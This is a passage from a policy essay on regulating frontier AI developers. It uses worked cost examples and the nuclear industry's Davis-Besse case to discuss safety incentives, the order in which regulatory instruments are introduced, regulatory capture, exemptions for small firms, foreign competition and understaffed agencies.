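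*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* finds that a rule requiring a model's provider to do more for safety can lead the businesses that use the model to do less. Tsoy finds similar results when the provider is liable for accidents. A government can avoid this by setting a minimum safety level for the finished product that is higher than the companies would have reached on their own.

Preemption can remove a second enforcer. Suppose a federal regulator becomes friendly with the industry and its chance of catching the developer falls to 5 percent. The expected fine is then $5 million, the total falls to $30 million, and the developer drops the measure. If state officials can impose the same fine and have a separate 15 percent chance of catching the developer, the combined chance is about 19 percent, the total is about $44 million, and the developer keeps the measure.

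### The order of introduction

Governments would do better to make companies' safety work visible first, then set standards based on what officials learn, and then attach rewards and penalties to those standards. A government that introduces everything at once will have to reward and punish companies before it can tell which ones are careful.

| Stage | What to introduce | Warning signs | Response |
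|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and access for auditors | outsiders reveal serious incidents first, or companies report only trivial ones | raise the penalty for silence and inspect more |
| Standards | a short list of required tests and precautions | every company passes at once, or serious incidents continue at companies that pass | replace the tests and add missing precautions |
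| Rewards and penalties | contracts, discounts and fines that depend on the standards | officials never refuse a reward or impose a fine, or spending rises while safety doesn't | re-check claims, end rewards that don't work and let another body enforce |

The order in which the government introduces these instruments matters, partly because companies defend rewards they already receive. If the government offered the $15 million in contract profit before it had good audits, careless developers would obtain certificates and then lobby against stricter checks. If it started with large fines, it might punish companies for skipping a test that turned out to be useless.

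In the first stage, officials need the power to stop an obviously dangerous model and to penalize companies that hide incidents. Victims should keep their right to sue throughout. Immunity and preemption should come last, if at all, because a legislature cannot judge what it is getting in return until the standards exist.

The European Union followed roughly this order when it published its code of practice in July 2025 and gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models a year later. American states have mostly reached the first stage. CSIS found that their frontier AI laws and bills share four main duties with international rules: writing a safety framework, publishing it, assessing risks and reducing them. Developers still decide most of the details.

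A government risks stopping after the first stage. Companies may publish long reports for years while officials say they need more information before setting a standard. Congress could prevent this by writing deadlines into the law, with fallback rules that apply if the regulator misses them. These could be existing rules, such as the safety chapter of the European code, which several leading American developers have already signed.

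Nuclear power does not fit this sequence neatly, because the NRC could already close plants when the industry started inspecting itself. The NRC's authority probably helped. The case suggests that the stages can overlap, and that a voluntary scheme works better when companies know a regulator is ready to step in.

### Capture by large companies

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. AI regulation is especially vulnerable to capture because a few rich companies employ most of the experts and hold most of the evidence.

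State legislation may already show some of this influence. CSIS reports that the most demanding frontier AI bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Following industry practice may be sensible, since companies had tested those practices and legislators could see they were workable. But a law that mostly requires companies to keep doing what they already do will not make the example developer buy its measure.

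The nuclear industry shows how a close relationship between a regulator and the companies it oversees can go wrong. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole almost through the reactor's steel lid. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had wanted an inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let the plant run into February. The agency's inspector general later concluded that it had done so largely to reduce the cost to the owner. Peer inspections by the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had not prevented the damage either.

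The regulator and the institute still work closely together, and jointly wrote the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026). Such cooperation helps officials understand what they regulate, but it also makes secrecy more tempting. In 1992, in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC*, a federal appeals court allowed the agency to withhold safety reports that the institute had given it voluntarily. Companies may be more candid in private, but the public then cannot tell whether officials acted on what they read.

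To counter capture, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat in its negotiations with companies and the right to enforce the rules themselves. For AI, some of that information would have to stay secret, so the groups might need security clearances. Governments can also keep several enforcers, make officials wait before they take jobs in the industry, and publish the reason each time they waive a rule. These measures don't prevent capture completely, but they do mean that a company has to win over more than one body.

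### Small companies, foreign rivals and weak agencies

Safety rules can hurt small companies most, because many of the costs do not shrink with the size of the business. The $40 million measure would cost the example developer 4 percent of its revenue, but it would cost a startup with $50 million in revenue 80 percent. Large companies may welcome a rule requiring such a measure because it keeps competitors out.

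Most startups should be exempt because their models are less dangerous. If the worst harm a model could do were $1 billion instead of $10 billion, the measure would save society only $5 million a year, far less than it costs. But a small company whose model could cause the full $10 billion harm is as dangerous as a large one. CSIS notes that American bills usually cover only companies above high thresholds for computing power, together with spending or revenue, while the EU sets a lower threshold and can also designate smaller models that pose a serious risk. The European approach is better because it can cover small companies with dangerous models, though officials need to give a company notice and a chance to object. A government that wants a covered startup to survive could pay for some of its testing.

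Foreign competition is a weaker objection to the cost of safety than to delay. $40 million is less than 0.1 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate, and a cost that small is unlikely to decide a race with China. A country can also apply its rules to every company that sells there, including foreign ones. If lawmakers still worry about the cost, they can replace the expected fine with a taxpayer-funded reward of $20 million.

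Delay is a harder problem, because a rule that holds back American models for months could help foreign developers catch up, and officials cannot easily stop people from downloading a foreign model. Governments should therefore reserve long delays for serious dangers and seek agreements with other countries on those dangers. Short tests during training would delay a release less than a long review at the end.

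Weak agencies may be the most practical problem in the United States. Any mix of instruments depends on the people who run it, and the government's testing centre is short of money and leadership. A levy of 0.1 percent of revenue would raise $1 million from the example developer and about $68 million from Anthropic, so money need not be the obstacle. Hiring will take longer than raising money, because the companies pay much more than the government.

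Until an agency can judge complicated evidence, it should enforce rules that need little judgment, such as duties to run a specified test or report an incident on time. Lawsuits, state officials and whistleblowers can cover some of what the agency misses. The agency should not offer discretionary rewards or flexible safe harbors until it has the staff to refuse companies that don't qualify.
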